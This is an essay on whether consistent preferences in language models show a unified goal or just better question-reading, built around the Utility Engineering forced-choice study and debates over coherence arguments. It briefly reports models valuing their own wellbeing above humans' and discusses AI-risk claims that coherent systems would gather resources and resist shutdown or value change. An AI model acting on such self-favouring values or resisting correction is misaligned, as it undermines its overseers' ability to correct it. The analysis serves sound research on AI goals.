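# Does consistency in AI models come from competence or from a unified goal?

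## Why might consistent answers be taken as a sign of a single goal, and what else could explain them?

A large language model learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Researchers look for order in a model's stated preferences by asking it thousands of questions, usually forced choices, which make it pick one of two outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested models of many sizes this way and found that larger models' answers fit a single ranking of outcomes better than smaller models' answers did. They concluded that value systems are emerging in these models, and that the models are doing more than parroting opinions from their training text.

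A larger model may give more consistent answers because it has a single goal. But it also misreads fewer questions, knows more about the outcomes it is choosing between, and is better at writing like a sensible person. Any of these could make its answers more consistent without giving it a goal.

Consistency and coherence are different properties. Consistency means giving the same or compatible answers when a question is repeated, reworded, or asked with its options reordered. Coherence is how well a set of choices fits a single ranking of the options. A model could be perfectly consistent and still incoherent if it always chose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

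### Rankings, cycles and scores

*Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017) uses the example of three pizza toppings. An agent's preferences over onions, pineapple and mushrooms are complete if, for every pair, the agent prefers one topping to the other or is indifferent between them. If the preferences are transitive, an agent that prefers onions to pineapple and pineapple to mushrooms also prefers onions to mushrooms.

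When both conditions hold, we can give each topping a number so that the preferred topping always has the higher number, such as 3 for onions, 2 for pineapple and 1 for mushrooms. This assignment is a utility function $U$, where $U(x) > U(y)$ exactly when the agent prefers $x$ to $y$. Only the order matters, so 100, 7 and 0 would work equally well. If the agent instead prefers mushrooms to onions but keeps its other two preferences, its preferences form a cycle, and no three numbers can represent them.

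An agent can easily avoid a single cycle by chance. Three forced choices among three toppings can come out in eight ways, of which six are rankings and two are cycles, so an agent that flips a coin each time avoids a cycle in three cases out of four. Coherence is more informative when there are many options. A hundred outcomes make 4,950 pairs, and if a hundred scores, one per outcome, predict nearly all of the answers, something is making those answers consistent.

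Much of the theory also covers gambles. An agent maximises expected utility if it values a gamble at the average of its outcomes' utilities, each weighted by its probability. The distances between utilities therefore matter, whereas a ranking uses only their order.

### One goal or many triggered dispositions

A unified goal is one set of priorities that guides a system's choices in every situation. The essay *Contra "Strong Coherence"* describes the extreme case, a system whose decisions approximately maximise the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states of the world. Its author doubts that humans, other animals or deep learning systems are like this, but labels the whole essay low-confidence speculation.

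The alternative to a single goal is a set of contextual values, separate dispositions that different situations trigger. Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 as an account of human values, calls these dispositions shards. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* quotes their description of human values as "sets of contextually activated heuristics" rather than a complicated set of drives fixed in the genes. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, illustrates the proposed mechanism. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre becomes active, and learning strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to meet the friend or tell a joke. Those thoughts then have more influence on decisions in similar circumstances. The same account might apply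 to AI systems, since developers often train them by reinforcement learning, which also strengthens whatever came before a reward. A 2023 episode of the podcast AXRP, with Pope as guest, contrasted "ruthless coherent utility optimization" with "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

The difference matters most when a system enters a situation that nobody has tested. Suppose a model answering a questionnaire ranks keeping a user's files safe above finishing a job quickly. If one set of priorities guides it everywhere, we can predict that it will not delete files to save time when it works as an agent with disk access. But if answering questions triggers one disposition and half-finished jobs trigger another, the questionnaire is poor evidence of how the model will treat files as an agent. The answers might look equally coherent in both cases, because a thousand forced choices in the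 same format test only one kind of situation.

A system whose values depend on context could also give coherent answers over some range of choices. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* quotes Turner, who treats utility as a measuring stick that helps a person reconcile such values, or "shards", in plans that don't waste resources. Someone who cares about both dogs and diamonds can trade them off sensibly in a particular situation without having a single utility function that applies in every context.

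### The argument from exploitation

The main argument for expecting capable systems to have a single preference ranking is that an agent without one can lose things it values and get nothing back. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a diner who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. The diner is about to receive a mushroom slice and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The cook then offers him a free swap to onion, followed by another to mushroom, and he accepts both. He ends up with the slice he would have had anyway, but is a penny poorer. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, meaning that another available strategy (here, keeping the first slice) does strictly better.

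The same kind of loss can happen without such an obvious circle. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She ends with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing in return. No consistent exchange rate between the fruits would have led her to make all three trades.

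Applied to AI, the argument is that a sufficiently advanced system will stop throwing things away like this, so its behaviour will fit some utility function. Writers on AI risk often go further and expect such a system to look goal-directed, gather resources and resist being shut down. If they are right, models should become more coherent as they grow more capable and approach that point, which is a large part of why the forced-choice results attracted interest.

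Yudkowsky's own conclusion is narrower. He imagines a hospital administrator who wants only to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget. To do this, the administrator must spend as if he put a consistent price on a life, but Yudkowsky notes that he need not have any such price in mind. Coherence also doesn't determine what an agent should value. Yudkowsky grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, but suggests that humans might be unable to spot the lapses of a much more powerful mind.

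### Two objections

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objects that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace explains his reasoning before replying to it in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). For a creature that does nothing but twitch on the ground, we can define a utility function over the entire history of the world that equals 1 if the creature does exactly what it in fact does at each moment, and 0 otherwise. The creature maximises this function perfectly, so it is "coherent", but nobody would call it goal-directed or dangerous. Grace adds the case of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline hasn't exploited him, because he wanted a trip to Paris and back. If every possible sequence of behaviour maximises some utility function, then learning that a system maximises expected utility gives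 no information about what it will do.

This trick works because it lets the utility function range over whole histories. Forced-choice experiments allow less freedom because researchers fix the options in advance as short descriptions. A model can fail the test by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A, so a finding that larger models have fewer such cycles is informative. But Shah's objection still rules out inferring that a system pursues a goal just because its answers fit a utility function.

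Elliott Thornley challenges an earlier step in the argument. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he finds that none of the theorems usually cited by writers on AI safety shows that an agent must maximise expected utility or else risk a dominated strategy. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be represented as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four axioms: completeness, transitivity, and two that govern gambles, independence and continuity. The theorem does not involve exploitation. Dutch book arguments do concern sure losses, but they constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem covers dominated strategies but assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

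Thornley thinks the argument fails at completeness. An agent can lack a preference between two things in two ways. If it is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make it prefer that one. But someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. Thornley calls this second case a preferential gap, and complete preferences have no such gaps.

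Thornley argues that an agent with such a gap can avoid exploitation by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Without this policy, the owner of the egg and the dollar might swap them for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar. With it, she keeps the album after the first swap. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she didn't prefer the egg to the album. Thornley argues that the policy protects an agent from every exploitation of this sort, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming, and it can reason backwards from later choices to earlier ones.

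John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts or commitments that complete them. In a comment on that post, Thornley replied that they had considered only one decision rule, under which an agent refuses any trade that one of its utility functions ranks below what it already has. Another post, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states the supposed theorem more precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general. Thornley seems to have the stronger case about what anyone has proved, but theorems won't settle whether real systems develop complete preferences anyway.

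When a language model is forced to choose between options, a preferential gap and indifference can produce the same answers. Thornley's test is to improve one option slightly and see whether that affects the choice.

### Pressure without proof

Grace replies to Shah that a consideration can make some behaviour more likely without ruling any out. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because it looks coherent from outside. She gives the example of two couples in parked cars. One couple is enjoying the stop. The other is deadlocked because one partner wants to climb a mountain and the other wants to swim, and they will probably drive off once they settle the quarrel. Similarly, an agent with conflicting preferences has a reason to change, even if some contrived utility function fits everything it has done so far.

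She sees three ways that pressure towards coherence could act: the agent may reform itself, its makers or a selection process may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. She also expects that a reformed agent will usually resemble its former self but waste less. A creature that traded between ten and fifteen blue balls for a red one will probably settle on a rate of about twelve, and it is very unlikely to start valuing twitching. If so, growing coherence would usually make agents more goal-directed.

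Grace doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, and she observes that humans remain incoherent after hundreds of thousands of years of it. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written primarily by Grace, lists rough conditions for an agent to reform itself. The agent must be able to detect the conflict among its preferences and change them. The likely loss from that conflict must be big enough to deserve attention, and the agent must see it as a reason to become coherent.

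A language model seems unlikely to meet these conditions when it answers questions about hypothetical outcomes, since no money changes hands. Training could more plausibly meet them, because reinforcement learning that scores a model on finished tasks will penalise plans that go round in circles. But that penalty acts on how the model carries out tasks. Further argument is needed to show that it also makes the model consistent in how it ranks a pet parrot against legal property rights for AIs, two of the outcomes that Mazeika and colleagues use.

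### What else could line the answers up

Suppose a model receives pairs of cities and must say which has more people. If it never makes a mistake, its answers are complete and transitive, and the population figures serve as a utility function that predicts every answer. Yet the model has no goal concerning population and would not act to make Lagos bigger.

If the model instead gets each pair right with probability $p$, independently of the other pairs, its answers for any three cities form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$. A model that guesses produces cycles in 25% of triples, one that is right 90% of the time produces them in 9%, and one that is right 99% of the time produces them in just under 1%. Real models would err more on cities of similar size, so these figures are only a guide. We would therefore see a falling rate of cycles if models were simply getting better at geography.

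*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, argues that if it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to whoever is modelling it. But a table of scores predicts the city model's answers very well, and no goal appears. For the reply to work, the scores would have to stay useful outside the quiz and predict the system's actions, not just its answers.

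Someone who thinks consistent preferences reflect a model's values can object that population is a fact, whereas no fact makes one outcome preferable to another, so the order in the preference answers must come from the model. But a model could treat "which would you prefer?" as a question about what people generally favour, and estimate that much as it estimates a population. Such estimates would not easily explain the cases Mazeika and colleagues report in which models value themselves above humans, though a model playing a particular character might still give those answers.

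The first alternative explanation to a unified goal is better understanding of the questions. This is the simplest competence explanation, meaning one in which a model becomes more coherent because it is more capable, while its aims stay the same. If this explanation is correct, coherence on preference questions should rise along with consistency on factual questions in the same format, which involve no preferences. Coherence should also drop when the options are obscure or badly worded, even for a large model.

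A model might instead keep track of its earlier answers and fit later ones to them. If so, its answers should be highly coherent within one conversation and less coherent when each question is asked in a new one. Mazeika and colleagues sampled preferences independently, so the simplest version of this explanation does not explain their result.

Training could also make a model consistent directly, by rewarding it for giving the same answer to different wordings of a question. If so, consistency should rise sharply after such training without any change in the model's size, even on subjects unrelated to any goal the model might plausibly have.

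Imitation could also explain consistent answers. Much of what a language model learns from was written by people with fairly stable outlooks, and a better model will imitate such a person more faithfully. On this account, the ranking belongs to the persona, the character the model is playing. If a user asks the model to play someone else, the ranking should change but remain just as orderly.

If a model has a unified goal, its ranking should hold steady across these changes, including fresh conversations and new personas. The ranking should also be more orderly than the model's accuracy on comparable factual questions can explain, and it should be reflected in what the model does when its choices have consequences. These explanations can also be true together. A model with real priorities would still express them more clearly as it got better at understanding the questions, so evidence that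 consistency depends on understanding doesn't by itself show that the model has no goals.

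## What did the study that linked coherence to model scale measure?

Mazeika and colleagues asked 23 chat models to choose between pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500 short descriptions. Eighteen of the models were open for anyone to download, and five were proprietary, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The outcomes range from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth, and others involve interest rates, office chores and citizenship for AIs. The researchers posted the paper in February 2025 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. All the models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results don't cover the much stronger systems released since.

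Each prompt presents two outcomes as observations about the state of the world and asks which implied state the model would prefer. The model must reply with only "A" or "B". For every pair, the researchers collected ten replies with the options in one order and ten with the order reversed, and pooled them. A model that picks one outcome in 16 of the 20 replies has an 80% preference for it. If position bias makes a model reply "A" every time, its preference comes out at exactly 50%.

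Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs. The researchers fitted each model's scores to only 8,965 of them, about 7%. They started with random pairs, then concentrated on outcomes that had similar scores so far or had come up in few comparisons. They tested the scores on separate, randomly drawn pairs.

### From choices to scores

A plain ranking can't represent an 80% preference, so Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian utility model, which takes its name from the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It treats the utility of an outcome $o$ as a quantity that varies from one answer to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu_o$ and variance $\sigma_o^2$. The language model prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever the value drawn for $x$ is the higher of the two. If the two draws are independent, this happens with probability $\Phi(z)$, where

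$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two mean scores, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the difference between the draws, which measures how noisy the comparison is. $\Phi$, the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve, turns the fraction into a probability. Suppose a kayak's mean is one point above a horse's. If both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the formula predicts that the model picks the kayak 84% of the time. If both variances are 2, the fraction is 0.5 and the prediction falls to 69%. A fitting procedure adjusts all 500 means and 500 variances until the predictions match the observed choices as closely as possible.

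The formula predicts a probability above 50% exactly when $x$ has the higher mean. It therefore can't predict a preference cycle, and it will fit badly if a model's answers are full of cycles. For this reason, the researchers treat goodness of fit as a measure of coherence. In the NeurIPS version they report fit as accuracy, the share of test pairs on which the scores pick the option the model usually chose. GPT-4o reaches 92.0%, while a simulated respondent that answers at random reaches 50.3%.

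GPT-4o's answers therefore have some order, but the random respondent is an awkward baseline for coherence. An agent that was indifferent among all 500 outcomes would have complete and transitive preferences, and 500 equal scores would represent them perfectly. If it flipped a coin whenever it had to choose, it would score about 50%, just like the random respondent. A poor fit can come from contradictory preferences, indifference, or a failure to understand the options.

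### What "scale" means in this study

The researchers describe their trends as effects of scale, but they plot each measure against accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. Accuracy on MMLU doesn't always increase with model size. Qwen2.5 1.5B, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, scores higher than Llama 2 13B, which has about 13 billion.

The table gives each measure's correlation with MMLU accuracy, as reported in the first version and the NeurIPS version. A minus sign means that the error or the rate of cycles falls as accuracy rises.

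| Measure | First version | NeurIPS version |
|---|---|---|
| Fit of the utility model | −0.77 (loss) | 0.76 (accuracy) |
| Average confidence in preferences | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Log probability of a preference cycle | −0.79 | −0.79 |
| Error in scoring gambles with stated odds | −0.91 | −0.87 |
| Error in scoring gambles with unstated odds | −0.77 | −0.68 |
| Error in scoring states by what they lead to | −0.66 | −0.56 |
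| Free-form choices that match the top score | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The coherence trends held up well in revision, but Mazeika and colleagues dropped a claim about the models' preferences. In the first version, they reported that models' preference for non-coercive power rose with MMLU, at a correlation of 0.33. In the NeurIPS version the correlation is 0.12, and they conclude that this preference neither rises nor falls.

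The choice of MMLU matters to the question of competence versus goals because MMLU and the preference test need almost the same skill. To do well on MMLU, a model has to read a short passage, weigh several lettered options and reply with the right letter. If coherence comes from competence, we would expect these correlations to be strong.

Many of the 23 models belong to the same few families, such as Llama and Qwen, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The study included only chat models, so it doesn't compare them with versions that developers had not yet trained to act as assistants. Newer models also tend to differ from older ones in size, skill and training at once, and a correlation across models can't separate the three.

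### Decisiveness and cycles

The researchers use average confidence as a stand-in for completeness. Confidence on a pair is the share of answers that go to the more frequent choice, so a 90 to 10 split counts as 90% and an even split as 50%. GPT-4o averages 90.3%. The random respondent averages 58.7%, which is above 50% only because twenty random answers seldom split evenly. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model could be as confident in randomly arranged preferences as in coherent ones.

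A model that got better at reading would score higher on this measure even if its aims stayed the same. If a small model can't understand the options and answers "A" by default, pooling the two orders gives each option 50%. Once the model can understand the options, its answers depend on their content and its confidence rises.

The researchers instead argue that this fallback, always picking "A", is a strategy models learn for expressing indifference when a prompt doesn't let them abstain. Their best example is GPT-4o, which, when offered $3,000 or a car, picked "A" whichever option was listed first. When they raised the sum to $10,000, it always took the money, and when they cut it to $1,000, it always took the car. GPT-4o does seem to find $3,000 and a car about equally good.

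They also point out that pooling the two orders makes the utility model fit much better across many models. This is weaker support, because pooling cancels any pull towards a letter, including one that comes from confusion, so it would improve the fit whatever caused the position bias. Indifference is believable for GPT-4o on a few close calls, but much less so for a tiny model that picks "A" on pairs as lopsided as a kayak against an asteroid strike. Even the car example doesn't settle whether the model is indifferent or has a preferential gap. Thornley's test uses a slight improvement to tell the two apart, and a jump of several thousand dollars is too big for that.

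To measure transitivity, the researchers sampled triples of outcomes and estimated how often a model's preferences among them form a cycle. They report that the probability of a cycle falls below 1% in the largest models. GPT-4o has the highest MMLU score in their ordering but doesn't seem to be one of these models, since its log probability of −1.61, on the chart's base-10 scale, is about 2.5%. The random respondent's −0.484 is about 33%. One coin flip per pair would give 25%, so their estimate probably counts cycles a little differently from that simple calculation.

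A 2.5% rate of cycles is low, but a model would produce the same rate on a quiz about city populations if it judged 97.5% of the pairs correctly and its errors were independent. The fall in cycles across models therefore shows that some kind of error becomes rarer. These could be errors in applying the model's own priorities or in judging which outcome most people would call better.

The researchers acknowledge another way that a model's knowledge can affect its scores. Their prompts don't specify a starting state of the world, so each model assumes its own. A model that believes cancer already has a cure may give a low score to the news that someone has cured it. The researchers found little distortion from this in practice, but it means a score reflects both what a model favours and what it believes.

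### Gambles, means to an end and free choices

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether models value gambles as an expected-utility maximiser would. For a lottery $L$, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, they compared the score $U(L)$ fitted from the model's choices with the probability-weighted average $\mathbb{E}_{o\sim L}[U(o)]$ of the scores for the outcomes. The gap between the two numbers shrinks as MMLU rises, and in the first version this is the strongest trend in the table.

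This is also the trend that depends most on arithmetic. A model that understands "50%" will place the gamble somewhere between $100 and nothing, and one that handles probabilities well will place it near the right point. Either model could do this while estimating how an ordinary person would rate the gamble.

Choices between guaranteed outcomes fix only the order of the scores. The distances between scores come from the Thurstonian assumption that choices are more lopsided when outcomes are further apart in value. When those distances also predict how a model rates gambles, its choices and ratings fit the same scale, which is a less trivial result. A model that was only good at estimating public opinion could also achieve this, but one with a loose collection of separate opinions probably couldn't.

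For gambles with unstated odds, the researchers used events such as a Democrat winning the US presidency in 2028. They compared a model's score for that event with the average of its scores for individual candidates winning. The gap shrinks as models get larger, which the researchers take as a sign that models do more than plug given probabilities into a formula. That seems right, but the task requires political knowledge of who the likely candidates are and how likely each one is to win.

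Next, the researchers tested whether models value some states as means to others. They wrote 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states and two end states. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and he ends up either promoted or burnt out. He is promoted 70% of the time if he works hard and 20% of the time if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, then working hard should be worth 0.7 and not working hard 0.2. The researchers looked for the pair of end-state values that best explained the model's scores for all four states, and measured the remaining error.

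The error falls as MMLU rises. When the study used unrealistic odds instead, so that effort made promotion less likely, the error stayed high and its correlation with MMLU was only 0.13. The first version of the paper took this contrast as a sign of "a form of causal reasoning" about how outcomes depend on each other. A later version says more cautiously that causal dependencies underpin the utilities "in some cases".

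This test would detect causal reasoning, which is a competence, even in a model with no goals for Bob's career. A model that has learned that effort usually helps and that people usually like promotions will rate hard work well above idleness. Its ratings will be consistent with realistic odds and inconsistent with absurd ones.

The free-choice test comes closest to measuring behaviour. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting from the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum in Boston the model would save from a fire, and checked whether the answer was the option with the highest score. The largest models chose that option more than 60% of the time. This matters because a ranking that worked only on "A or B" questions would be of little interest. But the score and the answer may both draw on the same knowledge. A model that knows Titian's *Europa* is the museum's most famous painting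 could score it highest and also name it when asked, while a small model may not know which paintings the museum has. The answer is also still a stated preference, because the fire is hypothetical.

In one experiment, Mazeika and colleagues deliberately changed a model's ranking by training Llama 3.1 8B on 10,196 forced choices to answer as a simulated assembly of US citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. Its free choices matched its top-scored option 36.6% of the time before training and 30.0% afterwards. The researchers suggest that the model kept using its utilities. But to show that the ranking drives free choices, we would need to see those choices change when the ranking changes. The 30% match could also have persisted because the training left the model's views on paintings largely unchanged.

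The researchers also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had flipped, and measured the severity of each flip by the gap between the model's scores for the two outcomes. More capable models gave severe flips lower scores, with a correlation of −0.64 between MMLU and the researchers' measure of willingness to change. Of the study's findings, this one looks most like evidence of a goal, because a system with a goal to protect would do the same. But competence could also explain it. The descriptions are hard to parse, and a reader who does parse them will see that coming to prefer an asteroid strike to less poverty is a change for the worse. The researchers say that the results don't indicate that present-day models actively resist changes to their values.

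### Scores in the activations

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether anything inside the models corresponds to the scores, since scores can summarise a model's answers accurately even if nothing does. They gave models one outcome at a time and recorded their activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. They then trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of those numbers, to predict each outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. With Llama 3.2 1B, the probe's scores predicted choices little better than chance. Accuracy rose with Llama 3.1 8B and again with Llama 3.3 70B, where it came close to that of scores fitted directly to the choices. Probes trained on deeper layers had lower error than those trained on early ones.

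The probe's input is a single outcome without the alternative, so the larger models seem to form some general evaluation of an outcome before any comparison begins. This adds evidence against the view that each answer is an isolated reaction to a particular pair.

The probe result doesn't show what the evaluation is about. If larger models represent how good most people would think an outcome is, a probe trained on their choices will find that representation, and researchers will label it utility. A probe for population would presumably work on the city quiz for the same reason. Reading a quantity from activations also doesn't show that the model uses it to decide anything. To test that, researchers would have to alter the activations and see whether the choices change.

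### What rewording the questions rules out

The researchers also checked whether the rankings depend on superficial features of the prompt. They translated the questions into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish, changed the capitalization, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They asked "Which of these choices would you select?" instead of "Which option do you prefer?", and replaced the letters A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2. They also placed the question after long extracts from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems. For each change, the new scores correlated strongly with the old ones. GPT-4o-mini's scores for seven sampled options barely drifted over ten checkpoints as more of the software material was added.

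These checks rule out the possibility that the ranking comes from the wording of one English sentence or from a bias toward answering "A". The translations also count against the idea that the model simply imitates the typical writer of whatever language it is using, since Arabic and English prompts would then give noticeably different rankings.

The changes all keep the meaning the same, and anyone who understands a question will answer it the same way when only the formatting differs. Good comprehension could therefore also explain the high correlations. Mazeika and colleagues ran the checks only on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two fairly capable models from one developer. Running them on the smallest models would have been useful, because if a model's answers changed when someone added a comma, that would suggest misreading more than a lack of priorities.

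The ranking changed a lot when the researchers told the model to answer as a different person. They opened the prompt with lines such as "You are Joe Biden" and compared the simulated politicians' scores. Bernie Sanders's and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's scores correlated at 0.98, but Sanders's and Donald Trump's correlated at only 0.13.

### The case that this is more than parroting

Mazeika and colleagues found that thousands of separately sampled answers fit one set of scores, and that those scores extend to gambles and free choices. They argue that there would be no reason for this if a model had picked up its opinions haphazardly from its training text. They add that a model may deny some of its preferences if asked outright.

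The study's main examples of hidden preferences are exchange rates between goods. For each good $X$, such as lives in a given country, the researchers fitted a curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln(N) + b_X$ to the scores for different quantities $N$, then calculated how much of one good has the same utility as a given amount of another. By this method, one life in Japan has about the same utility for GPT-4o as ten in the United States, and its own wellbeing has a higher utility than that of a middle-class American. Few people write down such comparisons, so it is hard to see which text the model would be repeating.

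The direction of these preferences is more reliable than their size. If two goods have the same slope $a$, the exchange rate between them is $e^{(b_j-b_i)/a}$. The exponential turns small differences into enormous ratios, so a huge ratio shouldn't be read as the strength of a desire. With a slope of 0.04, a difference of 2 between $b_j$ and $b_i$ gives a ratio of about $5 \times 10^{21}$. One bar in the first version's chart of individuals' wellbeing is labeled $6.4 \times 10^{21}$, and the corresponding NeurIPS chart has no such label.

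The broader argument counts against the idea that a model is parroting thousands of unrelated opinions, because its answers would not then line up this well. But it doesn't rule out another kind of parroting, in which a model learns from its text a single general estimate of how good things are and applies it to every question. Its answers would be orderly, extend to gambles, and include verdicts that nobody ever wrote down, just as a model can estimate the population of a town it has read little about. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' rankings resemble one another because their training text overlaps, and they accept that one could call this a bias from training data. They reply that utilities have far more structure than simple biases and make it possible to maximise something. But the structure of a ranking doesn't show where it came from, and a model can have utilities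 without maximising them.

Much of the disagreement is about what "values" means. In the NeurIPS version, the researchers claim to have established that language models have meaningful values "in a decision-theoretic sense", which requires only that the choices fit a utility function. Their data support that claim well. In the paper's opening figure, they go further and write that AIs "are acquiring their own goals and values". But good answers to the city quiz would also fit a utility function. To support the stronger claim, the researchers would at least have needed to give the same 23 models factual questions in the same format and show that preferences become orderly faster than factual answers do.

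## How much of the trend could come from understanding the question better?

A model's choices can become more orderly while its ranking of the options stays exactly the same. All that has to change is how often its answers depart from that ranking. Suppose a model has a fixed score $u$ for every option and chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-b(u(x)-u(y))}}$$

This is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve very close to the bell-curve formula that Mazeika and colleagues fitted. The number $b$ sets how closely the choices follow the scores. When $b$ is 0, the model chooses at random, and when $b$ is large, it almost always picks the option with the higher score.

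If three options have scores 0, 0.5 and 1, and $b=1$, the model picks the better of two neighbouring options 62% of the time and the best over the worst 73% of the time. Its three choices form a cycle if it gets both neighbouring comparisons right and the best-versus-worst comparison wrong, or the other way round. This happens with probability $0.62^2 \times 0.27 + 0.38^2 \times 0.73$, or about 21%. With the same scores and $b=6$, the probability is about 0.45%.

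| $b$ | Triples that form a cycle | Average share of answers going to the favoured option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (guessing) | 25% | 50% |
| 1 | 21% | 66% |
| 2 | 13% | 78% |
| 4 | 2.8% | 91% |
| 6 | 0.45% | 97% |

The ranking is the same in every row from $b=1$ down, but someone who saw only the percentages would conclude that preferences were becoming more transitive and more decisive, as Mazeika and colleagues found in larger models. GPT-4o's figures in that study, 2.5% cycles and 90.3% confidence, are close to those in the row for $b=4$, though this is partly luck because the two calculations differ.

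Some of the noise arises because language models draw each word at random from a set of probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. If the question is repeated enough times, the majority answer will agree with the ranking for any $b$ above zero, and the cycles disappear. But a model can also misread a question the same way every time. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked two OpenAI models to forecast events and found that rewording a question often changed the forecast a lot. When they repeated the identical question four times, randomness accounted for less than 20% of these large disagreements. Most of the inconsistency came from the wording, so repeating the same question would not remove it.

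### Reading better or caring more

In the formula, $b$ appears only multiplied by the gap between two scores. A model with $b=6$ and a gap of 0.5 makes the same choices as a model with $b=1$ and a gap of 3. So if a larger model chooses more decisively, it may have the same mild preferences as a smaller one and make fewer mistakes, or it may be just as prone to mistakes but have stronger preferences. Collecting more choices between the same options won't show which explanation is right, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the product.

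It helps somewhat to know what the options are made of. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and its standard deviation, a measure of risk. They assumed that a portfolio's value is

$$V = \mu - \beta R$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return, $R$ is the square of the return plus the square of the standard deviation, and $\beta$ says how much return the model will give up to avoid risk. A separate number, $\kappa$, multiplies $V$ and does the job of $b$. Because the researchers set the returns and risks themselves, they could estimate $\beta$ from how a model trades one against the other, and $\kappa$ from how sharply its choices respond.

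Their results include a real case of the pattern in the table. Between the 8-billion-parameter and 14-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3, $\kappa$ doubles from 0.311 to 0.632, while $\beta$ stays at about 0.003. One of their example questions offers a choice between a 12% return with a standard deviation of 20% and a 5% return with a standard deviation of 10%. Ignoring position bias, their formula predicts that the smaller model picks the higher return about 85% of the time and the larger one about 97%. The two models weigh risk against return in nearly the same way, but the larger one more reliably picks the option that this weighing favors.

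Other pairs fit this pattern less well. Between the 8-billion and 70-billion versions of Llama 3.1, $\kappa$ rises fourfold but $\beta$ also falls from 0.009 to 0.005, so the larger model is more tolerant of risk as well as more decisive. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a lower $\kappa$ than Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Anthropic sells Haiku as a lighter model. The Qwen result is also ambiguous, because the 14-billion model may understand the figures better or may give more weight to both return and risk in the same proportion. $\beta$ can't distinguish these explanations because it measures only how a model weighs risk against return.

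### When the model has to do what it chooses

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found the coherence trend again in choices with consequences. They tested 20 models from ten providers, from Llama 3.1 8B up to GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to write "A" or "B" on the first line of its reply and then start the task it had picked. The researchers count these choices as revealed preferences because the model gets the task it chooses.

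The researchers ran three experiments. In one, the model chose between a job and a version twice as long. Some jobs were tedious, such as converting temperatures or sorting words alphabetically, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. Another experiment offered the model pairs of questions to answer. Of the 200 questions, 180 came from Quora, and the researchers generated the other 20 to elicit what models write when they can write anything. The last experiment used 180 tasks from GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, spread over nine sectors such as real estate and health care. The researchers cut off each reply after 300 tokens, a few paragraphs at most, without warning the models.

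On the Quora-style questions, the probability of a cycle fell as capability rose, with a correlation of −0.67. Wang and colleagues measured capability with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several benchmarks, because many of these models are near the maximum score on MMLU. The result holds for six other measures, including the model's release date, with correlations between −0.64 and −0.82. Preference strength, the average distance of a model's choice probabilities from 50%, also rises with capability, with correlations of 0.51 for the questions and 0.55 for the GDPval tasks.

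These results suggest that the earlier study's trend isn't limited to strange hypothetical outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, but they don't resolve the worry about noise. The researchers counted cycles in individual choices, without averaging over repeats, so the calculation above applies directly. Their "preference strength" is the product of $b$ and the score gap.

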